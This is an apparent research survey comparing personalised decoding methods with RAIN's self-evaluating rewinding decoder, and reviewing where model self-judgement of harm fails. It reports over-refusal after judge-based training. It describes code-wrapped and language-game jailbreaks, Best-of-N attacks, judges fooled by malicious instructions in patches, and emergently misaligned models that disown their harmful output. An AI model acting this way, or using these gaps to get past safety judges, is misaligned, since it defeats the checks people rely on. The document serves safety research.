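The gap in average reward, 1.28 against 0.30, looks much larger than the gap in win rate, mainly because of humour. Humour accounts for more than three-quarters of the reward gap when qualities are tested one at a time, and for all of it when three are combined. When PAD combined the three, GPT-4 rated its answers funnier than those from prompting but less helpful. Most of the win rates for single qualities are even numbers, which would fit 50 prompts per quality. If that is the number used, 84% against 78% is a difference of about ten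 judgments out of 150.

The two measures also give different results for humour. Prompting barely raised the base model's humour score of −0.93, yet GPT-4 preferred the prompted answers 74% of the time. Chen and colleagues took their three scoring models and some of PAD's training data from earlier work on a method called Rewards-in-Context, so PAD may have learned what those particular models reward.

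To test PAD on preferences outside its training data, Chen and colleagues combined three pairs of opposites, such as "expert" or "elementary" and "informative" or "concise", into eight profiles. PAD beat both prompting and MetaAligner, which trains another model to correct answers, on all eight profiles. Some of these preferences may not have been entirely new, however. PAD's training data included HelpSteer2, a dataset whose ratings of answers include complexity and verbosity, which are closely related to "expert" and "concise".

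Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the method can do with a new preference. This limit grows in proportion to the distance between the new vector and the nearest one from training. But the proof assumes that some weighting of the learned features expresses the new preference. For example, no vector will help a user who wants answers in rhyme if none of the features reflects rhyme.

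The reward model added about 17 GB of memory, roughly the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, and decoding took two to three times as long. The same reward model could steer other base models without retraining. It raised the average reward for three of the four that Chen and colleagues tried, but did not change it for Llama-2-7b-chat.

PAD's advantage over preference prompting is weak evidence about RAIN, because a prompted model generates one answer without the self-evaluated search that would let it judge and discard parts of that answer. Given the same description of the user's preferences, RAIN might do better than prompting, since recognising a joke may be easier than writing one, but it might do worse if the model misjudges what the user finds funny.

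### Inferring preferences from choices

Kim and colleagues designed Drift for preferences that users have not stated. It infers them from 50 to 100 choices between answers, without training a reward model. It starts from a list of about 40 attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical", and uses a small language model to measure how strongly an answer shows each one:

attribute score = log p(answer | "You are an emotional AI assistant.") − log p(answer | "You are an AI assistant.")

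An answer counts as emotional if the added word makes it more likely. For each attribute, Drift adds up the scores of the answers the user preferred and subtracts the scores of those the user rejected. It then scales these differences into weights whose squares sum to 1. If the differences are 1.5 for "concise" and −0.5 for "emotional", the weights are 0.95 and −0.32.

During decoding, the small model computes logits once with each attribute in its prompt and once with none. Drift multiplies each difference by the user's weight for that attribute and adds the results to the main model's logits. The experiments used the seven attributes with the largest weights, so the small model ran eight times for each token. This roughly doubles the computation when the main model has 8 billion parameters and the small model has 1 billion. Both models must divide text into the same tokens.

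The scaling makes Drift stable with little data but also loses information. Differences of 0.15 and −0.05 would give the same weights as 1.5 and −0.5, so a user with weak preferences gets as much personalisation as one with strong ones. Drift also ignores overlap between attributes. If "concise" and "brief" were both on the list, it would count the same preference twice.

Kim and colleagues tested how well Drift predicted choices left out of its examples. For the user who asked about the Civil War, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly after 50 examples. Ordinary reward models trained on up to 40 examples from PRISM users had accuracy close to random guessing. The test covered only six PRISM users, because few had made enough choices. With thousands of examples per person, ordinary reward models reached about 80% or more, and Kim and colleagues accept that these models may overtake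 Drift when data is plentiful.

Testing the generated text required a judge for each user, so the researchers switched to synthetic personas, whose choices GPT-4 had made. The table shows how often a GPT judge preferred each method's answers to those of the unmodified Llama 8B model. Each method had 100 examples per persona.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 45% |
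| ARGS | 50% |
| Best of 10, chosen by a reward model | 54% |
| Drift | 63% |

A reward model trained on 100 choices was too inaccurate to be of much use to any procedure that relied on it. Reinforcement learning performed worst, producing answers that were worse for the user than those without personalisation. Even Drift lost more than a third of the comparisons.

Drift suggests a way to personalise RAIN that neither group has tried. Drift's attribute scores come from prompting a frozen model, so they are related to self-evaluation, and the user's choices determine their weights. A rewinding decoder could score its segments with the same weighted sum, and would then not need a description of the user.

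### Scoring answers from the generator's activations

The judge in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) is a network with 2.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the 8-billion-parameter reward models it is compared with. It can be this small because, like the probes that detect harm, it takes as input the generator's activations, in this case at the last token of the request, of the user's profile and of the answer. Ma and colleagues call this factorised ranking, because the large model processes the text and the small network only scores the answer. Unlike the probes, the network learns from texts users have written.

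The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 64 answers to each training prompt and compared each answer with the text the user had written, such as a headline or a review. They scored each answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and trained the network to predict that score. They then used the network to choose among 64 new answers on nine datasets, and compared its choices with those of an "oracle" that used the user's text to pick the answer with the highest ROUGE-L.

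The best general reward model achieved at most 23% of the oracle's improvement over a single answer, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. A larger, 30-million-parameter version of the small network achieved 12% to 66%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same task achieved 22% to 70%. The small network's choices also scored higher than the general reward models' on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, which the network had not been trained on.

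Ma and colleagues conclude that the generator already writes well-personalised answers and that the hard part is selecting them. There are probably fewer such answers than the oracle results suggest. Among 64 answers, a few will share more words with the user's text by chance, and the oracle picks those too. The same answer scored best on both ROUGE-L and BLEU in only 12% to 37% of cases, so much of the oracle's gain on one measure may matter little to the user.

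Three of the nine datasets have questions that call for long answers. For these, Ma and colleagues took the reference answers from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark they had created with other researchers to test reward models on personal preferences. Each item combines a question and a user profile with two answers, one that follows the user's personal criteria and one that violates them. *Personalized RewardBench* also compares each reward model's ranking on these pairs with the quality of the answers when the same model is used for selection or training. This check matters because a judge can do well on pairs with a clear contrast and still fail to find the best of many similar answers. On the three long-answer datasets, none of the four general reward models beat a single unselected answer when choosing among 64 answers.

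Another experiment by Ma and colleagues comes close to testing the kind of judgment RAIN would need. They ran SynthesizeMe, which writes a persona from a user's past choices and adds it to a language model's judging prompt. The model then compared the 64 answers in a pairwise knockout tournament. The task was to explain why a product or place would suit a user, and the table gives the ROUGE-L of the winning answers on data from three websites.

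| Judge | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a persona | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| The same model without a persona | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |
| Small network on activations | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| GPO, trained on users' labelled choices | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

The prompted judge achieved only 1% to 2% of the oracle's improvement, so its choices were almost random, and the persona made no useful difference. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Qwen wrote the answers, so this was not strictly self-evaluation. The judge also compared complete answers in pairs instead of scoring segments one at a time. But if a model of this size cannot pick a suitable answer when given the whole text, it would probably also do badly when given only the first few words.

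The table also does not show that the trained judges had learned individual users' preferences. When Ma and colleagues replaced each user's data with another user's, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including their own. Their explanation is that the generator had already seen the profile, so all the answers were personalised before selection. This is plausible, but it also means that the judges had learned mainly what people on these websites tend to write. The prompted judge may have done so badly because it had no examples of such reviews to learn from. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on users' own texts in general than for judging answers separately for each user.

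The small network can also steer a single answer while the model writes it. It intervenes only when the model's entropy is above 1, raising the logits of tokens that should lead to a higher score. This was about as good as choosing the best of two to four answers on most datasets, but slightly worse than one ordinary sample on news headlines.

### No direct comparison so far

Chen, Kim, Ma and their colleagues did not include RAIN in their main experiments, and Li and colleagues did not test RAIN on personal preferences. No published experiment seems to compare a rewinding decoder that uses a personalised question with a customised reward model for the same users. The rerun by Li, Wang and colleagues compared RAIN with reward-guided methods, but only for general preferences and with uncertain settings. Persona-judge is the closest in purpose, because it also relies on self-judgment during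 decoding.

PAD and RAIN differ in both how they evaluate text and how they search, so comparing them directly could not show which difference was responsible for the result. A fair test would have to separate the two, for example by running RAIN's search twice with the same base model and the same number of passes, once with the model's own evaluations and once with PAD's reward. A third run with the user's preference in the ordinary prompt would show whether either search improved the output enough to justify its extra computation.

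The users themselves would also have to rate the results. The experiments on PAD, Drift and factorised ranking always used another model or a count of shared words for the final evaluation. Kim and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because a dataset records only what people thought of the answers they were shown. Every new method produces new answers, and researchers would have to find the same people again to rate them.

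### Data, memory and privacy

Without a direct test, a developer can compare what the methods require. The estimates for RAIN come from its safety experiments and could be higher for a preference that most of the model's first drafts don't meet.

| | RAIN with a personal question | PAD | Drift | Factorised ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the user | A description | A description | 50 to 100 choices | Past texts or a profile |
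| Training | None | One reward model for all users | None, only the calculation of weights | A small network for each dataset |
| Extra memory | Very little | About 17 GB | A model of 1 or 2 billion parameters | Very little |
| Time | About 4 times ordinary decoding | 2 to 3 times | About twice the computation | Up to 64 answers, with cheap scoring |
| To change the preference | Rewrite the question | Rewrite the description | Add new choices | Replace the profile |

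RAIN needs the least preparation. A developer can use it for a new user or for a preference that nobody has collected data on. PAD is almost as flexible once the reward model exists, and it takes less time per answer. A service could share one copy of PAD's reward model among many users, so the 17 GB would not grow with the number of users.

None of the papers measures privacy, but the methods store different things. With RAIN, the service needs to keep only the description, which the user can read, correct or delete. The description may still be sensitive, for example, if someone asks for explanations suited to a reading disability. A reward model trained on one person's choices keeps traces of those choices in its weights. The person cannot inspect these traces, and deleting the original data does not remove them.

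Drift lies between the two. Its weights are readable, and because they come from a simple sum, a service can remove a choice by subtracting it. But they can also reveal things the user never stated. For one PRISM user who practised languages with chatbots, Drift inferred a strong preference for concise answers and a dislike of old-fashioned wording and proverbs. That is harmless, but the same calculation could pick up signs of a person's politics or state of mind.

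### Errors that a search can exploit

Every judge makes mistakes, and a search for high scores will find the texts that the judge scores too highly, so more search can make the answers worse. When a general reward model chose titles for research papers in experiments by Ma and colleagues, the ROUGE-L of its choices fell by 0.038 as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64. That drop is about a tenth of the small network's score. Each new candidate was another chance to find a title that looked good in general but was unlike anything the user would have written.

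The strength β has a similar effect in PAD. Raising it increased the reward scores at first, but beyond a certain point the answers became less helpful and less harmless. A user who asks for humour presumably still wants correct answers, but the preference vector may not reflect that.

RAIN's coarse verdicts and stopping rule give it some protection against searching for ever more extreme text. ARGS and PAD pick the highest-scoring token at each step and have no such stopping rule. However, RAIN uses the same model to write and judge, so the model may miss the faults it tends to produce, whereas a separate reward model may make different mistakes.

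Personalisation can also remove RAIN's safety check, if the operator replaces the question about harm with one about the user's taste. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the finished text with a separate safety model such as Llama Guard. In RAIN, the operator could ask both questions, but if the answers were averaged, a good match with the user's taste could cancel out a verdict of "harmful". Scoring every text judged harmful as −1 and asking about taste only for the rest would be safer, but would take up to four questions per verdict instead of two.

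## Where self-judgement is unreliable

Rewinding removes harmful text only if the judge detects it. RAIN's results suggested that models with 7 billion parameters often judge text too inaccurately for rewinding to work. Larger models also fail, for several reasons, so a fix for one kind of failure may not help with another.

### Harm the model does not recognise

Progressive Self-Reflection, which checks an answer every 32 tokens, did worst against disguised requests. One kind of attack, CodeChameleon, wraps the request in programming code. Another has the model play a language game with unusual rules. Phan and colleagues measured the attack success rates with an increasing number of checks:

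| Attack and model | No checks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | To the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-wrapped, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.4% | 92.3% | 91.4% | 80.6% | 70.7% | 60.5% |
| Code-wrapped, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.3% | 67.6% | 60.7% | 55.5% | 35.6% | 30.2% |
| Language games, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 85.2% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Language games, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 84.8% |
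| Language games, Llama-3.1-8B (only pre-trained) | 99.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The first check accounted for most of the improvement on HEx-PHI. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and these disguised requests, it accounted for only about a tenth, and checks after the eighth lowered the success rate of language games by another 14 points. In many answers the harm evidently became recognisable late, perhaps because the model first wrote harmless-looking code or set up the game.

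Phan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the model itself, since their method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful. The last row of the table complicates this explanation, because checking reduced the pre-trained Llama model's failures on language games almost to zero, even though it is the same size as the instruction-tuned model. The pre-trained model may have ignored the rules of the game and answered in plain words, which are easier to judge, but this is a guess.

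Separate classifiers solved only part of the problem. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 74.6% of code-wrapped requests succeeded without a defence and 31.5% succeeded with self-reflection throughout the answer. The rate was 38.5% with NemoGuard, the strongest classifier in the earlier comparison, and 40.6% with Llama Guard. PromptGuard and the PSA Detector, which examine only the user's prompt, stopped all of the requests. But neither lowered the success rate on JailbreakBench, so they probably detect the form of particular attacks more than the harm in a request. They might also block harmless requests that contain code, and Phan and colleagues give no figures on this. Still, a prompt classifier and self-evaluation seem to miss different things, and a developer can run the classifier just once, before the model starts writing.

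### Mistakes that writer and judge share

A second judge helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) compared the mistakes of several safety judges, including Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probability of a fixed label such as "harmful". Among 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev passed 30 as harmless with high confidence. Two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of those 30, respectively. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed only three or four.

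More capable models also missed nearly all the harmful answers that Jev missed. Lee and colleagues had people label 200 answers from models near the end of safety training, and ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed turned out to be harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The two human annotators did not both label any of the ten as harmful, so some of the answers that the models missed may be borderline cases on which people also disagree.

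These were separate judges with separate weights. The overlap should be at least as large when a model judges its own text, because whatever it failed to learn about a kind of harm is missing both when it writes and when it judges.

A model may also favour its own text. The 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* distinguishes self-preference, in which a model rates its own output above text by people or other models, from self-recognition, the ability to tell its own output from theirs. A model can show self-preference without self-recognition. RAIN compares only segments that one model wrote, so raising all their scores equally would not change their ranking. However, it could push a harmful segment's score above the value threshold and end the search too early.

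The bonus may not be equal, however. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traced self-preference to familiarity, with models scoring text higher when they assign it a higher probability. In RAIN, this would favour the segments the model was already most likely to write, making it harder for the search to move away from the model's first choice.

Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model may have written the better answer. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), this explains much of the preference in capable models. Unjustified self-preference persisted, particularly on tasks where the model did badly. Stronger models were wrong less often, but favoured their wrong answers more when they were. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced unjustified self-preference.

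Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model rates the same text differently when the text appears to be its own. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote code patches and then rated how likely each was to be correct. The table shows how often a randomly chosen working patch would receive a higher rating than a failing one.

| Where GPT-5's patch appeared | Working patch rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, as part of the user's message | 99% |
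| In the model's own previous turn | 92% |
| In the same turn as the rating | 89% |

Failing patches gained the most from the change of position in the conversation. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, so position mattered more than the stated author. Giving one of the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

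These results favour RAIN's separate judging prompt, which should avoid most of the bias. Progressive Self-Reflection appends the judging question to the unfinished answer, which takes less compute but resembles the setup in the last row of the table. Khullar and colleagues studied coding and computer-use agents, so the size of the bias in a rewinding decoder is unknown.

### More candidates, more chances to pass

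As with personal preferences, a longer search can make a judge's errors more costly. Suppose that a jailbreak makes every candidate answer harmful, that the judge misses 5% of harmful answers, and that the decoder keeps sampling until an answer passes or it runs out of attempts. The result depends on whether the judge's errors vary from one candidate to the next or depend only on the prompt:

| Maximum number of candidates | Harmful answer passes, errors vary by candidate | Harmful answer passes, errors depend on the prompt |
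|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

The figures in the middle column are 1 − 0.95ᴺ for N candidates. With 50 candidates, all of them harmful, the decoder finds one that the judge labels harmless about 92% of the time. Adding candidates therefore raises the best score but makes the decoder less safe. A decoder that refused after the first failed check would have let through a harmful answer only 5% of the time.

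The simplest protection is a low limit on attempts, with a fixed refusal once it is reached. Averaging several verdicts, as RAIN does, also makes a single mistaken verdict less likely to decide the outcome. But averaging cannot correct a judge that consistently misjudges harmful text phrased in a certain way, and a longer search is more likely to find such a phrasing.

Attackers already benefit from this effect in the opposite direction. In the Best-of-N attack, a program makes small random changes to a harmful request, up to 10,000 times, and counts the attack as successful if a judge flags any of the answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged, taken from this and other attacks. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). In one comparison, Best-of-N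 ranked as the strongest attack before correction for false alarms and the weakest after it. Longer optimisation did not consistently produce answers that people rated as more harmful.

An attacker searching for answers that the model flags as harmful also collects false alarms, while a defender searching for answers it rates as safe would collect harmful ones it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no data on missed harm because people labelled only the flagged answers.

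Reinforcement learning provides some evidence because it also pushes a model towards whatever a judge scores highly. Lee and colleagues trained models with Jev's probability of "harmless" as the reward for answers to harmful prompts. The share of answers that were harmful but confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, for example from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main Llama run. When they rounded the probability to 0 or 1, that share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Yet the success rate of direct attacks on the standard benchmark HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only HarmBench would have missed the problem.

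Rounding rewards removes information that could guide the model. With rounded rewards, 92% of the groups of eight answers to a harmful prompt received identical scores and so gave no training signal. RAIN's verdicts are similarly coarse, although it does not change any weights. Nobody seems to have compared rounded and unrounded scores in a tree search, but the result supports giving the search the judge's probability rather than just a yes or no.

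### When the model's values have changed

Self-evaluation depends on the model still judging harmful output to be harmful. Fine-tuning can undermine this through emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Two studies from 2026 examined how such models describe themselves.

The first study is encouraging. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct versions of the same material. They scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of ten answers to each question, and had the models rate themselves on a similar scale without seeing their answers. Across 15 models, the two measures had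 a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean they ranked the models in the same order.

After the wrong trivia answers, average harmfulness was 0.71 and average self-rated harmfulness was 0.62. After the correct ones, harmfulness dropped only to 0.43, while the self-rating dropped to 0.14. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, which now described themselves as largely harmless but still gave many harmful answers. Self-ratings were least reliable after the correct answers, when a developer would most want to know whether the repair had worked.

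In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a clearly aligned or a clearly misaligned AI system. The table also shows how often the worst of ten answers was harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers | Chose the misaligned description |
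|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the lower three rows behaved harmfully but always identified with the aligned system. They also tended to disown their harmful output. When the insecure-code model had to choose which of two answers it was more likely to write, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and only 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

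RAIN has a model judge whether a text is harmful, which is a different question from whether the model is misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues ran one test closer to RAIN's judgement, in which each model rated the harmfulness of its own answers. All the models rated harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high, and the same bias appeared when they rated other models' answers. Ratings that cluster near the middle might still rank two candidates correctly, but they would make a fixed threshold unreliable. The researchers caution that ordinary noise could produce the same pattern, since errors on a limited scale pull extreme scores inwards.

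When fine-tuning has altered a model's values, it is best to use a judge that has not gone through the same fine-tuning. A copy of the model from before the fine-tuning is an obvious candidate, though neither study tried it. If a model tried to deceive its judge, self-evaluation would lose most of its value, because the judge is the same model and would share that aim.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

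Some models judge a request correctly but don't act on that judgment. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, studied this in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They gave the models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, and divided each chain into risk awareness, risk analysis and choice of response. They used a language model to check whether the chain identified the risk, and Llama Guard to check whether the final answer was harmful.

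Mao and colleagues found that in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the risk and later overridden its own assessment. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%. They call this "self-jailbreak" and sort it into three types. In 57% to 59% of these cases, depending on the model, the model treated a warning as enough. In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance by supposing that someone asking about bombs could be a student. In the rest, it used faulty logic. These shares depend on how the labelling model defined recognition, and a passing remark about danger is weaker evidence of recognition than a firm verdict.

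RAIN and Progressive Self-Reflection have an advantage here because the model answers a question about harm and a program decides whether to rewind. The model therefore cannot give a warning instead of rewinding. However, if the judging prompt includes the chain of thought, the judge also reads the argument that the user could be a student, and may accept it. Leaving the chain of thought out of the prompt, or asking for the verdict before the analysis begins, could prevent this. Neither method was tested on reasoning models by its developers.

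Mao and colleagues trained the models instead. In one version, Safety Recomposition, the model rewrites the faulty analysis and then learns from the corrected chain. The other, Safety Backtrack, despite its name, keeps the faulty analysis and adds a self-check after it. Training ignores the faulty part, as RESET training ignores the unsafe opening. The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B over five safety tests and four reasoning tests. SafeKey is the safest earlier method in the comparison.

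| Version | Safety tests (lower is safer) | Reasoning tests (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| SafeKey | 9.6 | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9 | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1 | 84.9 |

Both versions were about as safe as SafeKey or safer, and lost much less reasoning ability. Correcting only the step that went wrong removed most of the failures, which supports the diagnosis.

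### False alarms on harmless text

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between "harmful" and "harmless" is coarse, and that false alarms would cause needless rewinds and make answers less fluent. Because most answers are harmless, even a good judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a judge that catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless answers raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. About five in six rewinds would then be unnecessary.

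The harm from wrongly flagging a harmless answer depends on what the model writes after rewinding. If it writes another harmless answer, the user loses a little time. But if a nurse asks about a dangerous dose and the judge flags every direct answer, a decoder that searches for an answer the judge will accept will move towards vagueness or refusal. More search makes this more likely, because the decoder has more chances to find an unhelpful answer that the judge accepts.

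Lee and colleagues observed a similar drift during training. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the cases Jev was uncertain about and used its verdicts as rewards. The trained Llama models refused 39% and 50% of the questions in OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for excessive refusal, compared with 29% for the original model. But they were not clearly safer on HarmBench than models trained with Jev alone.

A model may also refuse to judge text. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found that models with strong safety training, particularly Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally declined to assess undesirable content. A decoder that waits for a written verdict needs a rule for handling refusals. Progressive Self-Reflection avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of two words, which the model computes even if it would have refused to write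 a verdict.

### Disagreement between judges

Two papers from March 2026 came to almost opposite conclusions about language models as judges. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 models on 534 items covering harm, personal data, truthfulness and similar tasks. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.96 against human labels, and several open models with 32 billion parameters or more also did well. Most models with 8 billion parameters or fewer dropped out early, though Qwen2.5 7B did not. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four specialised safety judges averaged only 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures) on attack outputs split evenly between harmful and harmless answers.

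The choice of test items explains much of the difference. One person labelled all the items for Biskupski and Kleber, and only 34 of them were jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. It also counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not work. Its near-random accuracy therefore applies to difficult cases and not to ordinary text, though difficult cases are where a safety decoder's judge matters most.

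Combining judges did not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. On answers that three judges had all misjudged, the fourth judge's accuracy fell, in one case from 54% to 17%. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have stayed about the same.

A self-judging model may be no worse than outside judges in this respect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts of several safety judges. The defended model's own decisions agreed with each outside judge about as well as the outside judges agreed with each other, even though those judges had not seen the model's reasoning. However, judges that share blind spots can agree and still all be wrong.

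The disagreement also affects the evidence for rewinding. Most attack success rates in this field come from a single automated judge, so a small difference between two methods may depend on which judge the researchers chose.

### Whether repeated self-correction settles

If one self-evaluation is unreliable, a developer might ask the model to correct itself several times. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests this without outside feedback, using general instructions such as asking for an answer without stereotypes. It uses a 7-billion-parameter model for the text tasks and GPT-4 for two tasks with images.

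Performance improved and then levelled off, after six rounds on average in detoxifying text and usually after one in multiple-choice tasks. Answers to tests of social bias and jailbreak defence did not improve further after the first round. The model also became less uncertain with each round, and Liu and colleagues think this is why performance levelled off.

Convergence means only that a model's answers stop changing, which can also happen when the model has become confident in a wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues write of "convergence guarantees", but their evidence is that performance stabilised within five or ten rounds, which might not happen with other models or prompts. The stable state was also easy to disturb. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction in the second, fifth and eighth rounds, a measure of toxicity in the model's activations rose at once, despite the earlier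 moral instructions. An attacker whose text remains in the context could have the same effect.

Asking models to review their own verdicts worked less well. When Biskupski and Kleber had six models do this and correct any errors, nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate. F1 fell by only about 0.01 for the GPT-4o models and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by more for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

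The two findings are compatible because revising an answer gives the model a new instruction, whereas reviewing a verdict only repeats the original question. Both suggest that a decoder gains little from many rounds, as do the CARE experiments, in which extra retries did not help.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Using a different model as judge* removes the bias towards the model's own text. Khullar and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it separated working patches from failing ones 99% of the time, even if the patch appeared in the assistant's own turn. But the judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text, and a specialised judge is not necessarily better. On average, the five specialised judges that Biskupski and Kleber tested did worse than Qwen2.5 7B with a simple prompt. Granite 3 Guardian did beat Qwen in four of the six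 categories that Granite was built for, so a developer should choose a judge trained on the relevant kind of harm.

*Activation probes*, such as SingProbe, don't depend on what the model says about itself. In preliminary tests on emergently misaligned models, Weckauff and colleagues could detect harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately in the activations, along almost unrelated directions. A probe might therefore detect harm in a model that describes itself as aligned. Classifiers trained on one of the fine-tuned models also worked well on the others. However, if another language model supplied or checked the training labels, the probe may fail to detect what that model overlooked.

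*A calibrated threshold* tells the decoder which verdicts to trust. Lee and colleagues chose the lowest confidence at which Jev's verdicts were at least 95% correct on 100 labelled items, which was 0.93. Raising it to 0.99 made Jev miss far less harm with confidence, but left it uncertain about most answers:

| Confidence required | Harmful answers confidently passed | Answers left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
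| 0.93 | 11.2% | 19.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.9% | 63% |

A sample of 100 items is also small. For a newer version of Jev, one or two items would have moved the threshold to 0.86, so Lee and colleagues kept the old threshold, which still met their standard. A threshold is of little use if harmful and harmless texts receive similar scores. For one judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the chance that a harmful attack output scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, so no threshold could have separated them well. A rewinding decoder would need calibration on unfinished answers, including some written under attack.

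*Abstention* means that a judge gives no verdict when it is unsure and passes the case on. Among the answers Jev was unsure about in the human audit by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, as the second judge, caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 25.8% of the harmless ones. Abstention cannot help with the ten harmful answers that Jev confidently passed, because they never reached the second judge.

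Only people can check those, and they can check only a sample. The audit showed that human checks are worth doing even when a second automated judge is available. Jev had confidently passed some answers that another model, Qwen3Guard, had marked as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of these answers. Relying on Qwen3Guard would have overstated the number of Jev's confident misses seven- to ninefold.
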